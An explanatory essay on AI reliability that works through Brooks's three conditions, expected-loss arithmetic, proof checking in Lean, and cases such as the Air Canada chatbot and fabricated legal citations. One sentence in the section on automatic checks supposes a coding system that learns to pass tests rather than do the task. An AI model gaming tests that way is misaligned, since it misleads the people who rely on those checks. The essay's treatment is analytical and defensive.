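# When AI Is Reliable in Practice: Low Cost of Failure, Constrained Context and Human Oversight

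## The argument and its three conditions

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that regularly makes mistakes can still be dependable in use if the mistakes have almost no consequences, if the system works in a setting so narrow that little unexpected happens, or if a person catches the mistakes before they do harm. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the best-known version of this argument. Brooks once directed the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner. His current company, Robust AI, builds mobile robots for warehouses and factories.

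In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, a column in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, Brooks (2021) argued that nearly every successful use of AI relies on either a person somewhere in the loop or a setting where mistakes do very little harm. The column was meant to temper expectations of AI. In *My IEEE Spectrum Columns and Articles*, Brooks summarized it in one line as saying that everyone is misjudging how far along AI is.

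His examples were two iRobot products. The Roomba, which went on sale in 2002, was priced too low to include much AI, but this hardly mattered because its worst likely mistake was missing a patch of floor. That same year, iRobot began sending robots to Afghanistan, and later Iraq, to help soldiers disarm improvised bombs. A mistake could kill someone, so a soldier always directed the robot. By 2006, according to Brookings' *Robots at War*, insurgents in Iraq were mounting about 2,500 roadside-bomb attacks a month, and a disposal team went out on more than 600 calls in a typical tour. A robot that handled 99% of those calls correctly on its own would still have failed about six times per tour.

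### Boxing in

Brooks (2024) returned to the subject in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, which sets out three short "laws". One is that people who see an AI system do a task well overrate what else it can do. Another repeats half of the 2021 claim, that most successful deployments have a human somewhere in the loop, whose intelligence "smooths the edges". The third adds a condition that the column had left out, that builders must carefully limit how a system is deployed. Otherwise, they will meet a long tail of special cases that take decades to find and fix.

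A long tail is a large set of situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter. In driving, it includes blizzards, tumbleweed and loose sheets of styrofoam. Human drivers cope with these by using general knowledge that has little to do with driving, and a system without such knowledge must be trained for each one. Brooks calls the fixes "AI-complete", meaning roughly that making them would take a more powerful AI than the repaired system itself. The way out is to make the system's environment more like a chessboard than a street. This is called constrained context, and it means limiting the inputs a system receives, the places it works and the actions it can take.

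The 2024 list has no separate law for low cost of failure. The column used the Roomba as an example of that condition, but the laws use it as an example of a person in the loop, because it has a handle and its owner picks it up when it gets stuck. Both descriptions are accurate. Getting stuck does little harm partly because somebody is at home to free the machine. A real product can rely on two or three of the conditions at once.

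The person "in the loop" can have several different roles. They may be the user, as when someone picks the useful link out of a page of search results, or a worker whom the company would rather not mention. Brooks gives the examples of the remote helpers of driverless taxis and a large online seller's checkout-free supermarkets, where, by his account, people in India spent an hour or more reviewing video of each customer. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists other roles, including approving a plan, confirming a transaction, watching a stream of activity and investigating an incident afterwards. These offer very different protection. Investigating an accident, for example, may prevent the next one but happens too late to stop the first. The paper therefore recommends measuring what the person detects and how well they intervene, because having an approval button doesn't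 show either.

### Three ways to read the claim

Brooks's argument can be read as a description of past successes, as advice to builders, or as a claim about what AI can ever do. Some of these readings have much more support than others.

As a description, the argument rests on cases, many of them from Brooks's own companies, and he offers no count of deployments. It is also hard to contradict if any user counts as the person in the loop, since nearly every product has a user. It becomes testable if the person must be able to catch an error before it does harm. A counterexample would then be a system that succeeds in an open setting where errors do serious harm and nobody checks it. The definition matters for Robust AI's robots. Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* in July 2026 that they have no remote operators, but anyone on the warehouse floor can grab one and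 redirect it. On the loose definition a person is in the loop, though the warehouse's constrained setting probably explains most of the robots' success.

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, makes a parallel argument that successful commercial AI benefits from favourable institutional circumstances that war may not provide. This too attributes success more to the surroundings than to the quality of the model. The bomb-disposal robot fits the argument well, since nobody could constrain the setting it worked in and the army kept a soldier at the controls.

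The argument works better as advice, because advice can tolerate exceptions. Brooks tells builders to put boxes around their AI products and control where people apply them. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, published in April 2025, he forecast that developers would surround large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, with mechanisms to keep them boxed in, most of which did not yet exist. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) wrote more bluntly that more training does not necessarily make things better, and "Boxing things in does." His main example was the rapid improvement of coding assistants, a narrow field of use. That example is weaker than he suggests, because he describes the assistants as specialised LLMs, and specialising a model usually involves more training. It therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from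 the box and how much from a better model.

The boldest and least secure claim is about what AI can ever do. *The Myth Buster*, a *Newsweek* interview reprinted by Robust AI, argues that LLMs lack grounding, meaning a connection between their words and the world, and that humans will therefore always be in the loop. According to the 2024 laws, LLMs also cannot reason at all. That view is now outdated, since in August 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had found a new result about the Riemann zeta function, a central object in number theory.

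The advice about deployment does not depend on Brooks's low opinion of the models. A system that reasons well still makes some errors, and the harm they do still depends on where they happen and who is overseeing the system. With Claude's August result, for example, the model recommended that a human number theorist validate the work, two of Anthropic's mathematicians examined it, and a formal version passed a computer check. Brooks's long-tail argument also allows an exception, since it applies "unless" a system has the general capabilities that people draw on in unexpected circumstances. If models acquire those capabilities, builders can let them work in less constrained contexts.

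### Reliability belongs to a system in an environment

Engineers use "reliable" differently from everyday speech, where a reliable AI is one that is usually right. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's framework for managing AI risk, uses an international standard's definition of reliability as the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", over a given period and in given conditions. It defines accuracy separately, as closeness to the true value. Expressed as a number, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period in a stated environment, so it can't be calculated unless both are specified.

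*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) requires three things of any reliability claim: a definition of failure, an "operational envelope" that lists the intended users, inputs and tools, and documented evidence. The evidence holds only while those conditions stay materially the same. The definition of failure can change whether a system counts as reliable. A Roomba is unreliable if it fails whenever it misses a patch of floor, but it may be very reliable if it fails only when the floor is still dirty at the end of the week. The paper also counts it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person, whereas an ordinary accuracy score would mark the question as unanswered.

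They give an example of a wrong action where no single component appears to have failed. A maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it.

The reverse is also possible, and control engineers have a standard design for it, called the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the system but carries no guarantee of safety. A simple safe controller can do little more than halt the machine or carry out basic safe operations. A monitor switches control to the safe controller when its checks indicate that the high-performance controller can no longer be trusted. The neural network is as fallible as before, but its errors can do damage only if the monitor misses them. *GURU*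 (2026) traces the pattern to work by Sha in 2001 and describes its use in flight control and spacecraft. It also notes that digital safeguards in the nuclear industry are vulnerable to systematic software faults, because such a fault is present in every copy of a program and a second copy gives no protection against it.

When a system relies on human review, two almost equally accurate models can differ considerably in value. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out a task in several steps, on 750 audits of patient records. A typical question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict with a stated confidence, and a policy determined which verdicts to accept and which to send to a clinician. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was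 right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To meet a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%. An agent's value in such a system depends on whether the policy can pick out its wrong answers, which an accuracy score doesn't measure.

The model still matters. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong at the level of the model and others at that of the system or its setting. The same is true of reliability. A better model makes fewer errors in a given setting, which helps whatever else the builder does.

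### Expected loss

A short formula puts the three conditions on one scale:

**expected loss per task = error rate × (1 − catch rate) × failure cost**

The error rate is the share of tasks on which the AI system's own output or action is wrong. The catch rate is the share of those errors that a person or an automatic check stops before they do harm. The failure cost is the loss from one uncaught error, whoever bears it. Constraining the context mainly lowers the error rate, human oversight mainly raises the catch rate, and choosing tasks where mistakes do little harm lowers the failure cost. Constraining the context can also lower the failure cost, for example by capping the payments a system can approve.

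In an illustrative case, a system errs on 5% of tasks, nobody checks its work, and each error causes a loss of $100,000.

| Set-up | Error rate | Catch rate | Failure cost | Expected loss per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open setting, no check | 5% | 0% | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| Constrained context, no check | 0.1% | 0% | $100,000 | $100 |
| Constrained context with a check | 0.1% | 90% | $100,000 | $10 |
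| Open setting, no check, cheap errors | 5% | 0% | $200 | $10 |

The constraint cuts the loss by a factor of 50, and the check cuts it by another factor of 10. The last row, which matches the Roomba's situation, reaches the same $10 with the original error rate and no supervision because each mistake costs only $200.

Because the factors multiply, a builder can trade one for another. Brooks's rule of thumb, from a companion set of laws for robotics, is that a robot technology needs ten or more years after the laboratory demonstration to work 99.9% of the time, and ten more years for each further nine (99.99%, and so on). Oversight is attractive because a check that catches 90% of errors reduces uncaught errors tenfold, as much as another nine would, and a company can often set one up in far less than a decade.

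If errors are independent and any uncaught error counts as a failure, the same figures also give reliability, the chance of completing *n* tasks without a failure, as (1 − error rate × (1 − catch rate))ⁿ. Over 100 tasks, that chance is about 0.6% for the unconstrained, unchecked system and about 99% for the constrained, checked one. The formula does not include how much harm a failure causes. Less harmful errors reduce the loss, but they raise reliability only if they don't count as failures.

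Pan and colleagues calculate risk with a similar product, the probability of a violation times its expected severity. They warn that severity in AI agents is often heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. The average cost of an error can then be misleading. Suppose nine errors in ten cost nothing and the tenth costs $1 million, for an average of $100,000. If a reviewer catches the nine harmless errors and misses the tenth, the catch rate is 90%, but the review has prevented no loss. The formula still works if the failure cost is averaged only over the errors that get through. That average is $1 million here, so the last constrained system in the table would lose $100 per task instead of $10.

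## When an error costs little

Some errors do almost no harm even if nobody notices them. An online shop that shows a customer the wrong special offer loses, at worst, the sale that a better offer would have made. In Kennesaw State University's *Is Human In The Loop AI Doomed?* (2021), the analytics writer Bill Franks used website offers as his example of an automated decision that needs no human review. He saw the major risks in decisions that combine high impact, speed and volume, such as a driverless car's.

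Another advantage of recommendation systems is that users can ignore them. A viewer who dislikes a suggested film scrolls past it, and the streaming service can use that reaction to choose better next time. Nothing else happens unless the viewer accepts the suggestion.

Users can only ignore a bad suggestion if they can tell that it is bad, and this has become harder in search, where a single AI-generated answer has replaced the list of links. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) notes that Google's AI search once advised people to eat rocks and to glue cheese onto pizza. Those errors embarrassed Google but probably did little harm, since hardly anyone would follow the advice. The paper also cites a test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, in which ChatGPT Search was confidently wrong in 146 of 200 attempts to identify the source of a quotation. The test was run soon after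 the product launched, so it is a poor guide to current error rates. But a wrong newspaper name looks just like a right one, so this kind of error can do more harm than an absurd one.

An error also does less harm if someone notices and reverses it in time. Suppose a wrong entry in a customer database does $1,000 of harm if it stands but costs $10 to undo. If staff notice 95% of such entries in time, the average failure cost is 0.95 × $10 + 0.05 × $1,000, or $59.50. If they notice 99%, it falls to $19.90. Most of the cost comes from the few entries that staff miss, so in this case faster detection saves more than a cheaper way of undoing mistakes. A system that can only read data or make suggestions makes no changes that need to be undone, although a person may still act on what it reports.

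### When human review pays

Whether an error is cheap enough to leave unchecked depends on what checking costs. Review cuts the expected loss per task by a share equal to the catch rate, but the company pays for it on every case, including all the correct ones. Review therefore pays when

**error rate × catch rate × failure cost > cost of reviewing one case**

If a system errs on 5% of tasks and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, the reviewer catches an error in 4% of tasks, or one in 25. At $2 per review, catching one error costs $50 on average, so review saves money only if an error costs more than that.

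| Error rate | Catch rate | Cost per review | Review pays once an error costs more than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 80% | $2 | $50 |
| 5% | 40% | $2 | $100 |
| 5% | 80% | $20 | $500 |
| 0.5% | 80% | $2 | $500 |

If a model makes a tenth as many errors, each error must cost ten times as much for review to pay for itself. Companies therefore have a reason to remove reviewers as models improve, even though each remaining error does as much harm as before. Website offers hardly need this calculation, because even if every offer were wrong and the reviewer caught every one, a $2 review would pay for itself only if a wrong offer cost more than $2.

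The formula omits the errors reviewers sometimes introduce into correct outputs and the delay from review, which may matter more than the reviewer's wages. It also treats all cases alike, although a company could review only those where an error would be expensive.

### Automatic checks

Most of the $2 pays for a person's attention. A computer can do some checks for a fraction of a cent, so they are worth running even when an error would cost fairly little. Programming is the main example. A compiler, which translates source code into a form that a machine can run, rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. Tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. When a coding assistant's draft fails, the assistant can use the error message to try again. This takes a few seconds of computing and can fix a bug that might have cost thousands of dollars once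 the code was in use.

Suppose each attempt costs 10 cents and has a 20% chance of being right. If the attempts are independent and the check is perfect, the system needs an average of five attempts, or 50 cents, to get a correct result. With the check, the system delivers only correct work, even though the program alone is wrong four times out of five and would be useless for most purposes.

Real tests miss some errors, and retrying makes those misses matter more. If a model is right 20% of the time and the tests wrongly pass 1% of bad drafts, the tests will accept 200 good drafts and 8 bad ones out of 1,000, so nearly 4% of the accepted programs are wrong. With a model that is right 80% of the time, the same tests would leave only about 0.25% of accepted programs wrong. Both figures assume that bad drafts pass by accident. A system that learned to write code to pass the tests rather than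 to do the task would do worse.

Mathematics has a much stricter check. In the programming language Lean, a person or an AI system can write a proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed logical rules. If the kernel accepts the proof, the result follows from the axioms, regardless of how anyone came up with it. For a long time the obstacle was the labour of writing proofs in this form. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took roughly 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines that AI generated in 11 days.

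The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, depended on this kind of checking. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that a prose version ran past 250,000 pages and that Alpöge had not mastered large parts of the argument. No team of referees could have read it in a reasonable time, but Lean's community certified it as correct the next day.

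The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they did it:

- They confirmed that the formal statement was the right one. It already existed in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools compared the theorem that the code proves with Mathlib's statement and found them identical.
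- Several proof checkers, some of which outside contributors had written in other programming languages, accepted the proof.

Using several checkers protects against a bug in any one of them, and Lean's kernel has had such a bug before. The volunteers also ran the checkers on an inert export of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

Claude could make any number of false starts on this problem without much harm, because a wrong step in a Lean proof fails to compile and Claude could then try again. In a 250,000-page manuscript, the same mistake might have gone unnoticed for years.

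On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft of an informal proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). A colleague had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after it went online, Vakil added that several people using AI models had reported problems in it. AI-assisted reading can evidently find faults fast, but if those readers had found none, that would have been much weaker evidence that the proof was correct than a kernel's acceptance.

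### What a check cannot catch

A check compares the work with a specification, and the specification may be wrong. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Buzzard writes it in Lean in a way that looks right but allows zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. The false statement still compiles. Anyone who tried to prove it would discover the error, since Lean would accept no proof. A true statement that is weaker than the author intended is more dangerous, because a correct proof of it will pass every check.

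Something similar happened with the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. By Buzzard's count, 290 of the results came with Lean code, but in about 38 of those the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that Lean had checked these papers' main theorems, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might easily have assumed so. The code was still useful for the parts it covered. OpenAI has retracted three papers that had no Lean code because of a sign error, which is the kind of error that Lean's kernel catches.

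Reading the specification can be a large job. Buzzard points to a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. Just stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. This was not a problem for the Riemann proof because its statement was short and already in Mathlib.

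An automatic check limits the harm from an AI's errors only if it covers the errors that would do serious harm. Most software has no agreed statement of what it should do, so the gap between what is checked and what is wanted is usually wider than in mathematics. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, describes an AI that converted zlib, a library for compressing data, into Lean. The new version passed the library's tests, and the AI also proved that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. The proof is a strong guarantee against corrupted files, but it does not cover how small the compressed file is, so a program that stored everything uncompressed could satisfy the same theorem.

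### How cheap errors become expensive

A company deciding whether to review its system's work may count only its own costs. Suppose an error costs a customer $200 and the company $10 in handling the complaint. With the 5% error rate and 80% catch rate used above, a $2 review is worth doing because it prevents $8.40 of loss on average. But the company saves only 40 cents of that, so it skips the review. Advertising has the same problem. A platform that carries an advertisement for a fraudulent investment still gets its fee, while the person who clicks on it may lose their savings.

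Small errors also add up at high volume. A chatbot that answers 10 million questions a day and gets 2% of them wrong makes 200,000 errors a day. If each error wastes a minute of somebody's time, users lose more than 3,300 hours a day. At $30 an hour, that is 50 cents per error, or $100,000 a day. Human review would still cost far more than the errors do, because checking every answer at $2 would cost $20 million a day. But halving the error rate would save users about $18 million a year. High volume therefore makes it worthwhile to spend much more on improving the system, though not to review individual low-cost answers.

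That sum treats the errors as unrelated, but users of the same software often get the same wrong answer. Suppose 10,000 people in one district ask a chatbot for the deadline to register to vote, and each has a 1% chance of getting a wrong date. If the errors are independent, about 100 people get a wrong date, and almost never more than 140. If everyone gets the same answer, there is a 99% chance that nobody is misinformed and a 1% chance that all 10,000 are. The average is 100 people in both cases, but 100 scattered mistakes do far less harm to an election than 10,000 in one place. Shared errors are also harder for users to spot, since a friend who asks the same chatbot will confirm the wrong date. However, a single correction fixes a shared error for everyone who asks afterwards.

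A sample of past errors can easily miss the rare losses that make up most of the average cost. Suppose that out of 100,000 errors, 99,999 cost $1 each and one costs $10 million. The average is about $101, twice the $50 threshold, so review saves money if the reviewer is as likely to catch the expensive error as the others. But a company that examined 1,000 of its past errors would have a 99% chance of finding only $1 losses, and it would then conclude that its errors were cheap. It is safer to ask how much damage the worst possible error could do, and to limit that damage, than to rely on such a sample.

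### Misjudged stakes

**Air Canada.** In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot, customers could claim the reduction after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 to fly from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and the airline refused the refund.

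In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's mistake and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the company's website against another. That matters for any company that would argue users could have ignored a bad answer.

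The sum is tiny for an airline but large compared with the cost of a check. If 5% of answers are wrong and review catches 80% of those errors, an error of that size justifies spending up to about C$32 on reviewing each such answer. Questions about bereavement refunds probably needed a member of staff, even if questions about baggage did not. The case is weaker evidence about today's chatbots, since the conversation took place before ChatGPT's release and Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its system worked. It matters mainly because the ruling moved the loss from the customer to the company that had chosen to leave the chatbot unchecked.

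**Court filings.** A lawyer can strike out anything wrong in a chatbot's draft of a legal argument before filing it, but many have not done so. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions about invented citations and other material made up by AI. It held about 712 cases at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

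The number of new cases has begun to fall. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and does not think the total is large, all things considered. He may be right, but the database can't confirm it. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It doesn't include fabrications that nobody noticed or count the AI-assisted filings that were fine, so it can't show how often such filings contain fabrications or how often those are caught.

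Some people have misjudged what an error would cost. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a California lawyer who cited fictitious cases and holdings in three filings. A federal judge barred the lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered a payment of up to $10,000 towards the other side's legal costs. If looking up a citation takes $20 of a lawyer's time and exposes every invented case, a $10,000 penalty makes the check worthwhile even when only one citation in 500 is false. Beyond the penalty, opposing lawyers have to search for cases that do not exist, and judges have complained that the problem distracts them from the merits of the dispute. A quick lookup can confirm that a case exists, but not that the court held what the filing claims.

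**Voting information.** In autumn 2026 the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested how seven AI chatbots and search tools answered voters' questions before the US midterm elections. McQue (2026) reported the results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The researchers put common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to each system word for word, covering 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics contained a wrong or outdated fact, according to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

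Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had compared those answers with Claude's web answers and found them similar. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots' Voting Errors Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, reports this exchange. It also describes one of the worse errors, in which Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

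More than half of the errors were probably harmless. The researchers judged that 5.9% of the answers could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. At that rate, a million voters asking one such question each would get about 59,000 misleading answers. Nobody has measured how many people acted on a wrong answer, so the damage is unknown. But these errors have almost none of the features that limit the harm from a mistake. A voter who learns on election day that registration closed last week usually can't fix it, and a wrong date looks as plausible as a right one. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a think tank's study of six models, points out that the rules differ between states, and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. An answer that was correct in 2024 may be wrong now.

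The natural safeguard is a link to the election office. States United, a nonprofit that also tested chatbots on election questions, found that they often relied on crowdsourced websites instead of authoritative sources and sometimes failed to direct voters to official ones. Refusing to answer can do less harm than giving a wrong date, if the voter then asks somebody who knows. But it still does some harm, and that harm was uneven in Gardner's data, where the systems gave a refusal, an error message or no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

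According to a 20 October update in OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT now draws on registration rules, deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, which compiles them with state and local election officials. This should lower the error rate, and an official who corrects an entry can correct it for every user at once. A wrong entry would also reach every user, so the data has to be checked before it gets into the chatbot.

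## Constraining the context

When OpenAI connected ChatGPT to official election data, it narrowed the sources ChatGPT could use to answer voters. Most constraints on a system's context work the same way, by keeping out cases the system would handle badly. How much this helps depends on how many unexpected cases the system would otherwise face.

### Closed and open worlds

Brooks compares chess with public roads. Chess is a closed world in which both players see the whole board and no unknown kind of piece can appear. Programmers therefore never had to handle special cases one at a time. A program could search through possible moves, and faster computers let it search further ahead, until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A closed world also lets a system produce its own practice material. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and played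 44 million games against itself in nine hours.

A road is an open world because nobody can list everything that might turn up on it. A simulator can generate millions of miles of driving, but the unexpected events in it come from its programmers' imagination or the data used to build it.

The long tail of rare events takes a long time to deal with because developers seldom come across any one kind. Suppose a car can meet 10,000 kinds of rare event, each on one trip in a million. Together they affect about 1% of trips. A developer who records 100,000 trips will come across only about 950 kinds, and making the car handle those 950 cuts the share of trips with an unfamiliar event from 1% to about 0.9%. Coming across 95% of the kinds would take three million trips.

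This assumes that each kind of event needs its own fix, which is the most debatable step in Brooks's argument. The better a system generalises, the fewer kinds of event developers have to find and fix separately. For example, a car that avoids any large object in its lane doesn't need separate training for mattresses and sheets of styrofoam.

The long tail of rare situations would exist even if the world never changed. Distribution shift is a separate problem, a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it now receives. Snow is rare in Phoenix but common in Minneapolis, so if a company moves its self-driving cars from Phoenix to Minneapolis, a condition that was once rare becomes routine.

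### How a few cases cause most of the errors

Let *q* be the share of cases that fall outside a system's limits. Then:

**overall error rate = (1 − q) × error rate inside the limits + q × error rate outside them**

Suppose a system errs on 0.1% of cases inside its limits and 20% of cases outside them, and 1% of cases fall outside. In 100,000 cases, it makes 99 errors inside the limits and 200 outside. About two thirds of its errors come from that 1% of cases, and its overall error rate is three times what a test inside the limits would show.

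| Share of cases outside (q) | Overall error rate | Share of errors from outside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.10% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.12% | 17% |
| 1% | 0.30% | 67% |
| 5% | 1.1% | 91% |
| 25% | 5.1% | 99% |

When 1% of cases fall outside the limits, halving the error rate inside them removes only about 17% of all errors. Halving either the number of outside cases or the error rate on them removes about 33%. A model with more general ability would help most on these outside cases.

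### Ways to constrain a system

**Limiting inputs.** An insurer can have customers pick a claim type from a menu instead of filling in an empty text box, and a clinic can reject blurred scans before a model processes them. Such a limit works only if something enforces it. Nothing keeps pedestrians to crosswalks, but Uber's self-driving car was programmed to recognise them only in or near one, according to MITRE's *The Cult of AI*.

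Engineers limit a driverless car to certain places and conditions, which they write down as its operational design domain. The term comes from J3016, a standard by the engineering association SAE International, which defines it as the operating conditions in which a driving system "is specifically designed to function" (quoted in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)*, 2023). These conditions can include weather, geography, time of day and the type of road. Standardland's *ODD* describes one system that drives only in slow traffic on access-controlled freeways, in fair weather and with good lane markings, and another that stays within a mapped area, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

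The standard's levels of automation depend partly on the domain. A Level 4 car drives itself without human help inside its domain, while a Level 5 car has no such limits. iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles* describes an international standard for defining these domains and says that standard applies mainly to Levels 3 and 4.

Limiting what a system can do often reduces the harm from an error without making errors rarer. A self-driving car may misread a scene as often at 25 mph as at 50 mph, but it has a quarter of the kinetic energy. Similarly, a company can deny an AI agent permission to delete files. Pan and colleagues recommend enforcing such permissions through gates outside the agent that it can't override, because an instruction in its prompt only influences what it does.

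A builder can also change the setting to suit the machine, which the philosopher Luciano Floridi calls "enveloping". In robotics, an envelope is the space that a robot can reach. *Children of the Fourth Revolution* (Floridi, 2011) gives the dishwasher as an example of a machine sold with its envelope. Washing dishes at a sink takes eyesight and a careful grip, but inside a waterproof box with racks, a machine can clean them by spraying water at all of them.

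Floridi argued that people had been enveloping the world, or adapting it to suit machines, for decades without fully realising it, and that drones and driverless vehicles were having less trouble because their surroundings suited them better. This explanation attributes little of the improvement to better software, and it fits places that one company controls, such as a mine or a factory, much better than a city street.

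### Noticing the limit and falling back

Limits on a system's operating conditions protect people only if the system stops working outside them. Under University of York guidance on assuring autonomous vehicles, developers should show that the vehicle operates safely within its defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If they can't show that the vehicle is safe enough within those conditions, they may have to restrict it further.

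Some operating limits are easy to monitor. A self-driving car can check its position against a map and the time against sunset. Heavy rain is harder to monitor because it may degrade the sensors the car uses to measure it. Unfamiliar objects are the hardest, because the gap in training that causes the error can also keep the system from detecting that anything is unusual.

Software can also compare recent inputs with those from training. Detecting a single odd input requires a different test from detecting a gradual change in the inputs as a whole. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* lists several methods for monitoring medical AI, including tracking the distribution of a model's predictions and using CUSUM charts. A CUSUM chart adds up small deviations from an expected value and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, so it can reveal a slow drift that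 would look like noise on any single day.

Detection lets a fallback take over. iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the international edition of J3016, describes how this works in a car:

- At Level 3, the system asks a person to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds. If nobody responds, the vehicle may simply stop in its lane.
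- At Level 4, the system must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself, meaning a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. After a serious fault, for example, a car might switch on its hazard lights, pull onto the shoulder, park and call for help.

The system may have to drive outside its domain for a short time while it does this. A car that meets sudden fog, for example, has to keep driving in it until it finds somewhere to pull over. The fallback therefore needs to work in conditions that the domain excludes, but only well enough to stop safely.

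False alarms send tasks to the fallback unnecessarily. Suppose the system in the example above detects 90% of outside cases but flags 2% of inside cases by mistake. Its errors fall from 0.30% to about 0.12% of all tasks, but it now hands 2.9% of tasks to the fallback, and more than two thirds of those handovers are unnecessary. If the fallback is to stop a car in traffic, unnecessary handovers may be dangerous as well as annoying.

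### What testing can show about rare events

Developers want to show by testing that a system is safe before they rely on its limits, but this takes a very large number of trials when failures are rare. If each trial fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when *p* is approximately 3/*n*. A system with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing all *n* trials, so after *n* trials without a failure, approximately 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

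Three hundred trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 1%, and 3,000 show only that it is probably below 0.1%. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes three million trials without a failure, or more if any fail.

Cases outside the limits are even harder to test, because few of them turn up in a random test. If 1% of cases fall outside the limits, 3,000 random trials contain about 30 of them. Even if the system handled all 30 correctly, its error rate on such cases could be around 10%.

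Pan and colleagues recommend concentrating tests on the conditions most likely to cause serious failures, by injecting faults, corrupting inputs or staging bad weather. A developer who stages 300 outside cases and sees no failures can bound the failure rate for such cases at 1%. Random testing would take about 30,000 trials to establish the same bound. However, the bound covers only the kinds of case that the testers thought to stage. To convert it into an overall failure rate, the developer must also estimate how often such cases occur in use.

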